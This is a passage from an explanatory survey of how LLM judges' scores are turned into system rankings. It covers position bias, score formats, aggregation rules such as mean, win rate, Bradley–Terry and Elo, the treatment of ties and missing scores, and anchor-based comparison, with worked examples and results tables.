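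With verdicts in both orders, one can separate the judge's preference from its position bias. Gondara and colleagues scored each verdict from −2 to +2 in favor of whichever response came first. If $q$ is the judge's preference for a response and $b$ is its bias towards the first position, the verdict is $v_1 = q + b$ when that response comes first and $v_2 = -q + b$ when it comes second. This gives

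$$q = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{2}.$$

Verdicts of +2 and 0 give a preference of 1 and a bias of 1. Over 500 responses, the average bias was −0.33 for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, and +0.89 for Nemotron-3-Nano-30B. When the two responses were identical, Nemotron still picked a winner in 58% of cases.

Judging each pair of responses in both orders and averaging cancels a constant position bias. Suppose a judge compares systems X and Y on 100 prompts. It prefers X in both orders on 36 prompts and Y in both orders on 24, and picks whichever comes first on the other 40. X wins 76% if it always comes first and 36% if it always comes second. The average is 56%, which puts X ahead. But the systems look closer than they would if only the consistent verdicts counted, since X wins 60% of those.

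Judging each pair in both orders doubles the judge's work. Putting the responses in random order requires only one verdict per pair, and the position bias roughly averages out over many prompts, but the results are noisier. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tests whether a model's internal activity during one judgment can predict if swapping the order would change the verdict.

How much position bias distorts a ranking depends on which responses get which position. In *JuStRank*, each system's response always came first and the anchor's second. The judge's bias therefore raised or lowered all the systems' scores similarly, which may not change their order much. In contrast, the bias favored some responses over others in Gondara and colleagues' tournament, where each pair of responses was compared once and the one listed earlier always came first. On prompts with four responses, Nemotron's winner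 was the first on the list 67.5% of the time, although the list was in no particular order of quality.

Rating responses one at a time avoids this problem, but the order of the rubric, the judge's written list of criteria, can still affect the ranking. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), switching from a fixed rubric order to a balanced mix of orders changed the top-ranked response in 21% to 38% of cases, even with GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge.

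### Which kind of score ranked systems best?

Gera and colleagues averaged tau over the ten LLM judges and the different aggregation rules. The average was 0.75 for ratings out of 100, 0.74 for verbal grades, 0.71 for comparisons with the anchor and 0.68 for yes-or-no probabilities. Ratings and verbal grades did significantly better than the other two, which was surprising because many researchers recommend comparisons.

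The best kind of score depended heavily on the judge, however. These are the taus for five of the judges, using plain averages of the scores:

| Judge | 0–100 rating | Verbal grade | Comparison with anchor | Yes-or-no probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
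| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Average of all ten LLMs | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

GPT-4o did best with comparisons and GPT-4o-mini did worst with them. In the last row, comparisons were hardly worse than ratings when the team used plain averages.

A variance analysis, which estimates how much each choice affects tau, confirmed this. Its measure, partial eta-squared, is the share of the variation that a factor explains after removing the effects of the other factors. It was 0.81 for the judge model, 0.51 for the kind of score and 0.78 for the interaction between them, meaning how much the effect of the kind of score differs from judge to judge. *RankJudge* (2026) found similar evidence by ranking the judges themselves, once by their comparisons and once by their separate ratings. The two rankings had a tau of only 0.66, so a judge that is good at one task may be worse at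 the other.

Some reward models did surprisingly well for their size. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, with 8 billion parameters, reached 0.823, while the best LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B with verbal grades, reached 0.827. That difference amounts to three or four of the 1,711 pairs of systems, and Qwen had more chances to do well because the team tried it with four kinds of score. However, Eurus-RM-7B reached only 0.64, and InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter reward model did no better than its 7-billion-parameter one.

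### When comparisons did better

Gao and colleagues came to a different conclusion about comparisons. They ranked 18 systems high on Arena's leaderboard, and their judges either rated each response from 0 to 9 or compared the responses of every pair of systems in both orders. With 500 prompts, this takes 9,000 ratings or 500 × 18 × 17 = 153,000 comparisons. In the simple version of the comparison, the judge named the better response, and in the other it used a five-step scale like the one in *JuStRank*. The table gives the taus on Arena-Hard prompts when systems are ranked by their average rating or by a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the comparisons.

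| Judge | Rating | Simple comparison | Five-step comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

Simple comparisons greatly helped the two Llama models and several other weak judges, while the strongest judges did as well or better with ratings. The five-step scale usually gave worse results, except with Qwen2.5-72B on these prompts. With only 18 systems, reversing one pair changes tau by 0.013, so the smaller differences mean little.

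The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they tested different kinds of comparison. Judges in *JuStRank* used the five-step scale, compared each system only with the anchor, and saw the responses in one order. When Gao and colleagues combined the five-step scale with the same anchor, Llama-3.1-70B's tau was 0.67, compared with 0.82 for simple comparisons of all pairs. They also replaced missing verdicts with random ones, which penalizes weak judges for failing to follow complicated instructions.

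The ratings differed too. Gao and colleagues used expected scores, and many of their weaker judges gave nearly every response the same score, so the averages barely separated the systems. On AlpacaEval's prompts, Llama-3.1-70B's average ratings had a tau of 0.40. When the team instead counted a win for the higher-rated response on each prompt, the same ratings reached a tau of 0.73, close to the 0.76 from direct comparisons. Counting wins helped much less on Arena-Hard prompts, where it raised tau from 0.48 to 0.56.

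Another possible reason is the choice of model. The paper lists Llama 3.1 under the names of its base versions, which aren't trained to follow instructions, while *JuStRank* used the instruction-trained versions. If the names are accurate, this difference could explain why Llama-3.1-8B's ratings had a tau of 0.10 in one study and 0.68 in the other. GPT-4o-mini, however, did clearly better with ratings than with comparisons in both studies.

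Comparing all pairs also takes many judgments. When Gao and colleagues allowed only as many comparisons as ratings, comparisons kept some of their advantage over ratings for certain open models. Under that limit, using more prompts worked better than making more comparisons on each prompt.

### Tuning the judge's settings

Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, tested 4,480 judges by combining 80 prompts, seven open models, four temperatures (which control how random a model's output is) and the option of comparing responses in one order or both. To save money, they tried every judge on 400 human-labelled battles, the best 1,200 judges on 1,200 battles, and the best 400 of those on 3,548. The search cost about 2,000 dollars, and they estimate that testing every judge by ranking systems would have cost about 2 million.

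The form of the judge's answer mattered almost as much as the choice of model. The best form was to show the judge both responses and have it score each one from 0 to 10. This worked better than having it name the winner, choose from a preference scale, give one number for the preference, or rate each response on five criteria. Averaging the scores over both orders of the responses also helped. Higher temperatures hurt, although *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* reports little effect of temperature on two other judges. Asking the judge to explain its verdict or to write its own answer to the prompt first made it less accurate.

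Salinas and colleagues chose the settings by how often the judge agreed with people on single battles, but they also tested three of the selected judges at ranking 20 systems. A medium-sized judge reached a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with Arena, compared with 0.90 for Arena-Hard's GPT-4 judge, at about a hundredth of the cost per verdict. The larger judge reached only 0.86, but 20 systems are too few for any of these differences to be reliable. All seven models date from 2024, before most judges could reason at length before answering, and Salinas and colleagues warn that this ability could change which settings work best. Their advice against asking for explanations is the most likely to be out of date.

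## How are the scores of single responses turned into a ranking of systems?

One system can outscore another on more prompts or by larger margins, and the aggregation rule determines which of these counts. In this made-up score matrix, a judge rated three systems from 1 to 10 on five prompts. The last four rows show the results under four common aggregation rules, with each rule's leader in bold.

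| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Prompt 2 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Prompt 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Prompt 4 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Prompt 5 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Mean | 6.6 | **7.4** | 6.0 |
| Median | **8** | 7 | 5 |
| Win rate | **0.70** | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Bradley–Terry strength | **+0.58** | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean puts B first because of A's terrible answer to the last prompt. The other three rules put A first.

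### What each rule counts as quality

Let $x_{k,l}$ be the judge's score for system $l$ on prompt $k$, with $K$ prompts and $L$ systems. The mean is

$$\text{mean}_l = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} x_{k,l}.$$

The mean treats every point as equally valuable, wherever a system earns it. A is one point ahead of B on four prompts and eight points behind on the fifth, so it loses by four points in total. This is reasonable if one very bad answer does more harm than four slightly better answers do good. But it relies on an eight-point gap in the judge's scores being eight times as important as a one-point gap.

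The median is the middle score in a system's column after sorting. It measures how good a typical answer is, so A's median is 8 whether its last answer scores 1 or 8. With coarse scores, many systems have the same median. Gera and colleagues ran into this problem with ratings and verbal grades, so they report medians only for reward models and yes-or-no probabilities.

The win rate compares systems prompt by prompt:

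$$\text{win rate}_l = \frac{1}{K(L-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m \neq l}\left(\mathbb{1}[x_{k,l} > x_{k,m}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[x_{k,l} = x_{k,m}]\right).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so in this version a tie counts as half a win. A outscores B on four prompts and C on three, so it wins 7 of its 10 battles. In *fev-bench*, a benchmark for forecasting programs, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) describe the win rate as the chance of beating a randomly chosen other system on a randomly chosen task. The size of each win does not affect the win rate.

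A Bradley–Terry model uses the same wins. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of prompts on which system $i$ outscores system $j$, and let $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The fitted strengths are the values of $\theta$ that maximize

$$\sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} \log \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j).$$

Only differences between strengths matter, so the strengths in the table are set to average zero. Multiplying them by $400/\ln 10 \approx 174$ puts them on the Elo scale, where A is at +100, B at 0 and C at −100.

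A's lead of 0.58 over B gives it a 64% chance of beating B under the model, which also predicts a 76% chance of beating C. A actually beat B on 80% of prompts and C on only 60%. The model can't reproduce both figures because it gives each system one fixed strength, so A should win more often against C, the weaker opponent, than against B. The predictions still add up to A's seven wins, since 5 × (0.64 + 0.76) = 7.

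### Why win rate and Bradley–Terry usually agree

The total is right for every system. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each strength is zero, which gives

$$W_i = \sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\,\sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j),$$

where $W_i$ is the number of battles that system $i$ won and $n_{ij}$ is the number of battles between $i$ and $j$. So the fitted model predicts exactly as many wins for each system as it really had.

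In a complete score matrix, every pair of systems meets once per prompt, so all $n_{ij}$ are equal. If A's strength is greater than B's, A has a better chance than B of beating any third system, and a better than even chance of beating B. The right-hand side is therefore larger for A, so A must have more wins. Sorting systems by strength thus gives the same order as sorting them by win rate.

This matches the results of Gao and colleagues. For ratings and for simple comparisons of all pairs, the two rules had identical correlations with Arena's ranking for all twelve judges and both sets of prompts. The rules gave different results for five-step comparisons, probably because of how the team converted these verdicts into wins. A strong preference became six wins, a slight preference two, and a tie one win for each side. Pairs with many strong preferences therefore had more battles than other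 pairs.

Agreement between average win rate and Bradley–Terry is not much evidence that a ranking is reliable. In *DashArena* (2026), a small judge model compared dashboards made by eight systems. Win rate, Bradley–Terry and a close relative of Bradley–Terry that uses a normal distribution all gave the same order, which the paper presents as a sign of robustness. But win rate and Bradley–Terry were almost certain to agree, because the ranking used 3,325 of the 3,360 possible comparisons (28 pairs of systems on 120 tasks). Changing the tasks did affect the order. When the team removed one topic at a time, tau with the full ranking fell as low as 0.857, and some systems moved by up to two places.

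### Missing scores and unequal schedules

A score may be missing because the system crashed or returned nothing, or because the judge refused to assess the prompt. If A's last score were missing and the designer averaged the other four, A's mean would be 8.0 and it would overtake B. Ignoring missing scores can thus raise a system's rank when it fails on its worst prompts.

When every system has a score on every prompt, an easy prompt raises all the systems' means by a similar amount, so it hardly affects the differences between them. If some scores are missing, a system can gain just because the missing ones are for difficult prompts. Comparing two systems only on prompts that both answered removes this advantage, but it doesn't account for a system that fails to answer hard prompts, whether deliberately or because of how it works.

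Some benchmarks therefore handle a missing result according to its cause. In *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for translation between Japanese and English, a system that refuses or returns nothing loses that comparison, but if the judge refuses, the benchmark drops the comparison. Shchur and colleagues replace a failed forecast with the result of a simple baseline program, which is a milder penalty than counting it as the worst possible result.

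Missing comparisons can also make the win rate unfair. Suppose two systems, D and E, each have 100 battles, split in different proportions between a strong opponent and a weak one.

| | Against the strong opponent | Against the weak opponent | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System D | 40 wins in 80 (50%) | 18 wins in 20 (90%) | 58% |
| System E | 8 wins in 20 (40%) | 64 wins in 80 (80%) | 72% |

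D did better than E against both opponents, but E has the higher win rate. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these results puts D ahead by 0.53, which corresponds to a 63% chance of beating E. *JP-TL-Bench* reports both win rate and fitted strength, and notes that the two rankings can differ slightly because a win over a strong opponent adds more to the fitted strength.

On Arena, some pairs of systems met far more often than others. In the data that LMSYS published in 2024, GPT-4-Turbo had met Claude 2.1 in 3,053 battles and Llama-2-7B in 106. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, this would affect only the precision of the estimated strengths. But real systems do better against some opponents than their strengths predict, so the estimates also depend on which pairs met most often. LMSYS therefore divides each vote's weight by the probability of choosing that pair. This is meant to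 estimate the strengths that the systems would have if all pairs met equally often, but it gives a lot of weight to the few votes on rare pairs.

Unlike a plain win rate, a Bradley–Terry model of a judge's verdicts can correct for position bias by including a term for it, as Arena's model of its votes does. *Studying Detection Rule Generation as a Unified Task* (2026) used a judge to compare rules written by different methods and modeled the outcomes with $\sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j + \gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the advantage of appearing first. After fitting all the parameters together, it set $\gamma$ to zero to calculate win rates without position bias.

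### How other systems affect the order

The win rate and the Bradley–Terry strengths depend on which systems take part, even if the matrix is complete. Suppose someone adds three copies of C to the five-prompt example. A beats C and each copy on three prompts, and B beats each of them on four. A then wins 4 + 4 × 3 = 16 of its 25 battles, and B wins 1 + 4 × 4 = 17. B moves into first place under both rules, although no answer from A or B has changed and A still beats B on four of the five prompts.

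Means and medians don't have this problem, because a system's mean or median depends only on its own scores. *Better than Average* (Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) found that the effect rarely caused trouble in real data. The risk is probably greater on a leaderboard with many versions of the same model. A developer who only wants to know whether A is better than B can avoid the problem by comparing the two directly.

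### Why Elo depends on the order of battles

Elo changes two systems' ratings after each battle, using

$$R_A' = R_A + \kappa\,(S_A - E_A), \qquad E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

$S_A$ is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, $E_A$ is the result that the current ratings predict, and $\kappa$ (usually called the K-factor) scales the change in the ratings. The ratings change more when a result is further from the prediction, which itself depends on the earlier results.

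If Elo uses only the battles between A and B in the five-prompt example, and both start at 1400 with $\kappa = 32$, A's final lead depends on the order of the battles. A ends 70 points ahead if it wins four times and then loses, as in the table, and 90 points ahead if prompt 5 comes first, so that it loses once and then wins four times. A Bradley–Terry model for these two systems gives A a lead of 241 points in either order. If each system had won one battle, Elo would put the winner of the later battle about 3 points ahead.

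This makes sense in chess, where players improve or decline and recent games are better evidence of their current strength. LMSYS argued that it suits chatbots less well because most models don't change and the site has the full history of battles, so it can fit all the battles at once. A hosted model can change, though, if its developer updates it without notice. When LMSYS adopted Bradley–Terry, it began to list two versions of GPT-4 separately and found that their ratings were 49 points apart.

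The order of battles affects Elo ratings most when systems are similarly strong. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) simulated 1,000 battles and shuffled the same results into different orders. Ratings were stable if one system won at least 60% of the time, but with win rates near 50% the leader could depend on the order. In one simulation, A was barely better than B, and B was much better than C. With $\kappa = 16$, B finished 41 points ahead of A in a single order, but A was 7 points ahead when ratings were averaged over 100 orders.

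Boubdir and colleagues recommend averaging Elo ratings over at least 100 orderings of the battles. LMSYS had done something similar with 1,000 orderings, but the confidence intervals were too wide. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, add that ratings updated one battle at a time never converge to the true strengths, even with unlimited data, whereas ratings fitted to all the battles together do, if true strengths exist. Gao and colleagues left Elo out of their study because it depends on order.

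The problem also affects programming contests. *When Elo Lies* (2026) reports that the same model's Elo score on Codeforces, a contest website, varies widely with the order of its submissions, the choice of contests and chance. A leaderboard that reports "Elo" scores may not have this problem, since many fit a Bradley–Terry model and only use the Elo scale.

### What to do with ties

A tie can count as half a win for each system, count as a win for neither, or be dropped, and this choice can change the ranking.

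| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Ties count as half | Ties count as no win | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System F | 40 | 40 | 20 | 60% | 40% | 67% |
| System G | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

F loses much less often than G, but it ranks lower if a tie counts as zero wins. *JuStRank* counted ties this way in its win-rate rule. For its Bradley–Terry rule, it used Arena's code, which counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. The choice of rule made little difference, even with verbal grades, which often tie. With Qwen2.5-72B's verbal grades, tau was 0.827 for the win rate and 0.817 for Bradley–Terry.

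Ties also have different causes. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026) had a judge compare each pair of outputs in both orders, and recorded a tie if the judge preferred a different system each time. Such a tie may come from position bias and be weak evidence that the outputs are equally good.

A tie may also come from the prompt. Counting a tie as half a win pulls the two systems' estimated strengths together, which assumes that a tie is evidence of similar ability. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that ties are more often a sign of an easy question. They used three sets of Arena votes, with 106,000 battles between chatbots, 24,000 between search systems and 30,000 between models that can read images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were ties.

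The team went through the battles in order and predicted each result from the ratings so far. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved accuracy by 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating method, even though the predicted battles still included ties. The improvement was largest for Elo, whose accuracy on the search data, for example, rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Leaving out the same number of battles at random didn't help, so the gain didn't come simply from making fewer updates.

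To find out where ties come from, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on questions with a difficulty of 0, and 35% more likely on those with a subjectivity of 0. But the gap between the two systems' ratings hardly predicted ties. Even in the 10% of battles with the largest gaps, ties were only 4% to 11% less likely.

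These are small gains in predicting human votes, and the study didn't test whether leaving out ties improves a judge's ranking. The argument also matters less for a complete score matrix. If a prompt is so easy that all the systems tie, counting ties as half gives each of them $(L-1)/2$ extra wins, which doesn't change their order. On Arena, one pair of systems may happen to get more easy questions than another pair, and the extra ties then make the systems in the first pair look more alike than they are.

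### Does the choice of rule matter in practice?

Peyrard and colleagues give the most detailed case for counting wins. They point out that systems' scores come in pairs, because the systems answer the same prompts. For two systems, the three conditions for ranking A above B are:

- mean: A's mean is higher than B's
- median: A's median is higher than B's
- Bradley–Terry: the median of the differences, $x_{k,A} - x_{k,B}$, is above zero

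In the five-prompt example the differences are 1, 1, 1, 1 and −8. Their median is 1, so Bradley–Terry favors A, and their mean is −0.8, so the mean favors B. Comparing the medians of each system's own scores can also go wrong, by favoring the system that scores lower on most prompts. If one system scores 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and another scores 2, 4, 0, 8 and 10 on the same prompts, the second scores higher on four of the five, but its median is 4 and the first system's is 5.

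In simulations with known strengths, the mean, the median and Bradley–Terry did equally well on clean data. Extreme scores distorted the mean's rankings, and mixtures of easy and hard prompts distorted the median's, but Bradley–Terry handled both. In 296 real evaluations of translation, summarization, image captioning and dialogue systems, the mean and Bradley–Terry disagreed on only 9% of system pairs but ranked a different system first in 40% of the evaluations. The scores came from older automatic measures such as BLEU, which was among the most affected by the choice of rule, so the results may differ for LLM judges.

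Peyrard and colleagues conclude that researchers should replace the mean with Bradley–Terry. In their view, someone who trusts the mean when the two methods give different rankings must believe that the better system loses on most prompts. If a few hard prompts matter most, they say, the test set should contain more of them. This is good advice for designing a test, but a company choosing a customer service chatbot may well prefer B to A in the five-prompt example, because one disastrous answer is worse than four slightly weaker ones.

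Comparing each rule's ranking with human votes can't resolve this disagreement, because the comparison favors rules that count wins. Arena's voters don't record how much they prefer an answer, and Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to their votes. Gera and colleagues acknowledge that they also define a better system as one that wins more often.

Even so, Gera and colleagues found that the aggregation rule had no significant effect overall. In their variance analysis of the LLM judges, its partial eta-squared was 0.02, far below that of the judge model. But this is an average across judges, and the rule did matter for some of them. The table shows Kendall's tau between the judges' rankings and Arena's.

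| Judge | Mean | Median | Win rate | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B (reward model) | 0.823 | 0.809 | 0.816 | 0.819 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B (reward model) | 0.800 | 0.793 | 0.762 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, comparison with anchor | 0.822 | – | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, 0–100 rating | 0.812 | – | 0.812 | 0.805 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, 0–100 rating | 0.773 | – | 0.813 | 0.814 |
| Mistral Large, 0–100 rating | 0.750 | – | 0.802 | 0.809 |

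Switching from the mean to Bradley–Terry corrects the order of about 50 of the 1,711 system pairs for Mistral Large's ratings, but it reverses about 32 correctly ordered pairs for ArmoRM. Averaging results across judges and reward models partly cancels such effects.

Gao and colleagues found much larger differences. The table shows the Spearman correlation between Arena's ranking and the rankings based on their judges' ratings.

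| Judge | Prompts | Mean | Median | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | AlpacaEval | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Arena-Hard | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | AlpacaEval | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Arena-Hard | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Arena-Hard | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | AlpacaEval | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | Arena-Hard | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

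Counting wins greatly improved the ranking on AlpacaEval's prompts when Llama-3.1-70B was the judge. When Mixtral-8x7B was the judge, it improved the ranking on AlpacaEval's prompts but made it much worse on Arena-Hard's, so knowing the judge isn't enough to choose the rule. GPT-4o's rankings were good with every rule.

### Clustered scores

The mean and Bradley–Terry can rank systems differently when a judge's ratings are nearly identical, as those from Gao and colleagues' weaker judges were. Suppose a judge gives one system 7.02 and another 7.00 on each of 95 prompts, then gives them 4 and 7 on each of the remaining five. Those five prompts give the second system the higher mean, 7.00 against 6.87. Bradley–Terry ranks the first system higher because it wins on 95% of the prompts.

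Which ranking is right depends on whether the gap of 0.02 reflects a real difference in quality. If the judge scores the better answer higher, but only slightly, counting wins recovers information that the mean mostly loses. Gao and colleagues give this explanation for why Bradley–Terry helped weaker judges. The extra weight on small gaps probably also explains the cases where it did harm. If small gaps come from something irrelevant, such as slightly different wording, counting wins gives them as much influence as large gaps. The mean almost ignores them, so it does better if the judge is right about the few large gaps.

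This also explains most of the conflict between the two studies. The judges in *JuStRank* gave ratings in whole numbers, so answers that seemed almost equally good usually tied. Gao and colleagues used expected scores, which almost never tie, so nearly every tiny gap became a win. The same happened in *JuStRank* with Mistral Large's yes-or-no probabilities. Gao and colleagues also tested weaker judges on fewer and more similar systems. Both studies found that the choice of rule matters little for strong judges with well-spread scores.

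Once the judge has scored the responses, trying several rules for turning scores into a ranking takes almost no extra work. If the rules order two systems differently, the designer can look at the prompts where the two systems' scores differ most and check whether the judge was right about them. If most of the differences are tiny, the designer can also treat those below some threshold as ties and check whether the order changes.

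A compromise is to give a win more weight when the gap between the two scores is larger. *JudgeArena* (2026) converts the judge's two scores into a probability that one response is better, then fits the Bradley–Terry model to these probabilities instead of to wins and losses. A large gap therefore counts as nearly a full win, and a tiny one as nearly a tie. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the estimated Elo ratings were off by 54 points on average. A 54-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 58%.

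It isn't clear that using probabilities works better than counting whole wins. *Who can we trust?* (2026), which mainly proposes a Bradley–Terry model that also estimates each judge's reliability, compared both versions for eight small judges that ranked texts by relevance. Probabilities gave the higher correlation with the correct order for five judges, and whole wins for three. The test covered only seven queries and ranked texts, not systems, so it is weak evidence of which version would rank systems better.

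## Can all systems be compared with one reference system?

A judge that compares every pair of $L$ systems must give $L(L-1)/2$ verdicts per prompt. Comparing each system only with the anchor takes $L-1$. For 10 systems, that is 9 comparisons instead of 45, and for 100 systems, 99 instead of 4,950.

Li and colleagues reported a cost of 20 dollars per system for the first version of Arena-Hard, or two cents per verdict. The benchmark's data cover 72 systems, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*. At two cents per verdict, ranking them costs about 1,400 dollars with an anchor, while comparing all 2,556 pairs, also in both orders, would cost about 51,000 dollars. Each new system adds 20 dollars with an anchor, but 1,440 dollars if it is compared with all 72 others.

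### How AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use an anchor

AlpacaEval compares each system with an anchor, which is now GPT-4 Turbo and was originally Davinci003, chosen by Tatsu Lab. For each prompt, the judge gives a probability that it prefers the tested system's response to the anchor's. The system's win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the anchor scores exactly 50% against itself (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*).

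Arena-Hard fits a Bradley–Terry model to its judge's verdicts, which are given on a five-step scale. If every system is compared only with the same anchor, and each battle is simply a win or a loss, this model ranks the systems in the same order as their win rates. A system that wins a share $w$ of its battles has a fitted lead over the anchor of $\ln(w/(1-w))$, which always rises with $w$.

The anchor's own place does depend on the scoring rule. Suppose three systems beat the anchor in 90%, 90% and 45% of battles. Bradley–Terry ranks the anchor third, just above the system it beats in 55% of battles. But if the anchor's score is its average win rate against the other three, it gets 25% and comes last, below the system with 45%.

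Using an anchor takes fewer comparisons than pairing every system with every other. It also keeps old results stable, because adding new systems doesn't change existing win rates against the anchor. Dubois and colleagues wanted to keep this property, so they fitted their correction for response length separately for each system.

### What an anchor assumes

A ranking based on an anchor puts system A above system B because A did better than B against a third system, the anchor. This relies on transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C.

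Transitivity can fail over a set of prompts even if the judge is consistent on each one. The invented example below shows a judge's order of three systems on each of three prompts.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | A | B | C |
| Prompt 2 | B | C | A |
| Prompt 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B on two of the three prompts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. With C as the anchor, B ranks above A because B beats C on two prompts and A beats C on only one, although A usually beats B when the two are compared directly. Using A or B as the anchor also ranks the other two systems in the opposite order to their direct comparison.

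In a milder failure, the winners are consistent but the win rates are not. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AlpacaEval's prompts. GPT-4-Turbo had a 50% win rate against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o had a 68% win rate against Claude 3 Opus. If a single strength for each system determined the win rates, GPT-4-Turbo would also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. GPT-4-Turbo therefore ties with GPT-4o when GPT-4o is the reference system, but leads it by four percentage points when Claude 3 Opus is.

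### How often judges break the assumption

Xu and colleagues tested two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. Each judge compared every pair of responses twice in each order, and the team averaged the four results. They then counted the prompts on which the three verdicts for a trio of systems contradicted each other. They treated an average preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, so they also counted a contradiction when a judge preferred A to B and B to C but rated A and C equal. The table shows the share of contradictory prompts with and without this rule.

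| Trio | Judge | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (far apart) | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4-0314 (similar) | GPT-4-Turbo | 8.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (far apart) | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4-0314 (similar) | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9% | 2.0% |

When ties are excluded, only true cycles remain, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. These were rare, even among similar systems. GPT-3.5-Turbo's high figures come mostly from its strong position bias. When it gives opposite verdicts in the two orders, they average to about 50%, which counts as a tie.

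Position bias also seems to matter for the better judge, GPT-4-Turbo. On the similar trio, swapping the responses left all three of its preferences unchanged for 217 prompts, and the preferences were contradictory for only one of those prompts. The other 588 prompts had 67 contradictions. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is one cause and the judge's own reasoning is another, since some contradictions remain without the bias. But one case in 217 is weak evidence for the second cause. Position bias may not fully explain the other 67 either, because swapping tends to change the verdict when two responses are about equally good, and such responses are hard to order anyway.

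Asking GPT-4-Turbo to explain itself before answering raised the number of prompts with fully consistent preferences from 217 to 301, but it also raised the number with contradictory preferences from 68 to 153. A checklist of criteria for each prompt hardly helped, leaving 64 prompts with contradictory preferences.

Contradictions on single prompts mostly disappear in the average over all prompts. The overall win rates of the 20 systems in the study formed no cycles, except for one that appeared when each pair of responses was judged only once, in random order. Qwen1.5-72B then beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B.

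Even so, the anchor affected the ranking. The team used each of the 20 systems as the anchor in turn, and only 20% of systems had the same place in all 20 rankings. Between any two of these rankings, an average of 61% kept their place. This measure is strict, because swapping two neighbours changes both their places. Some of the changes are likely to be noise. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 70% has a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points, so chance alone could produce much of the four-point gap in the example with Claude 3 Opus.

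### How much better is comparing all pairs?

Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament, in which the judge compares every system with every other, and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the judge's average preferences. They compared this method with using AlpacaEval's usual anchor, taking Arena's style-adjusted ranking as the gold ranking. The table gives Kendall's tau.

| | Anchor | All pairs |
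|---|---|---|
| Without length correction | 0.632 | 0.684 |
| With length correction | 0.821 | 0.863 |

For 20 systems, correcting the order of one pair raises tau by about 0.01. So comparing all pairs of systems, instead of comparing each system with one reference, fixed five of the 190 pairs without the length correction and four with it, but took ten times as many comparisons. Correcting for length fixed 18 pairs and needed no extra verdicts, though part of that gain arises because the gold ranking was also adjusted for length.

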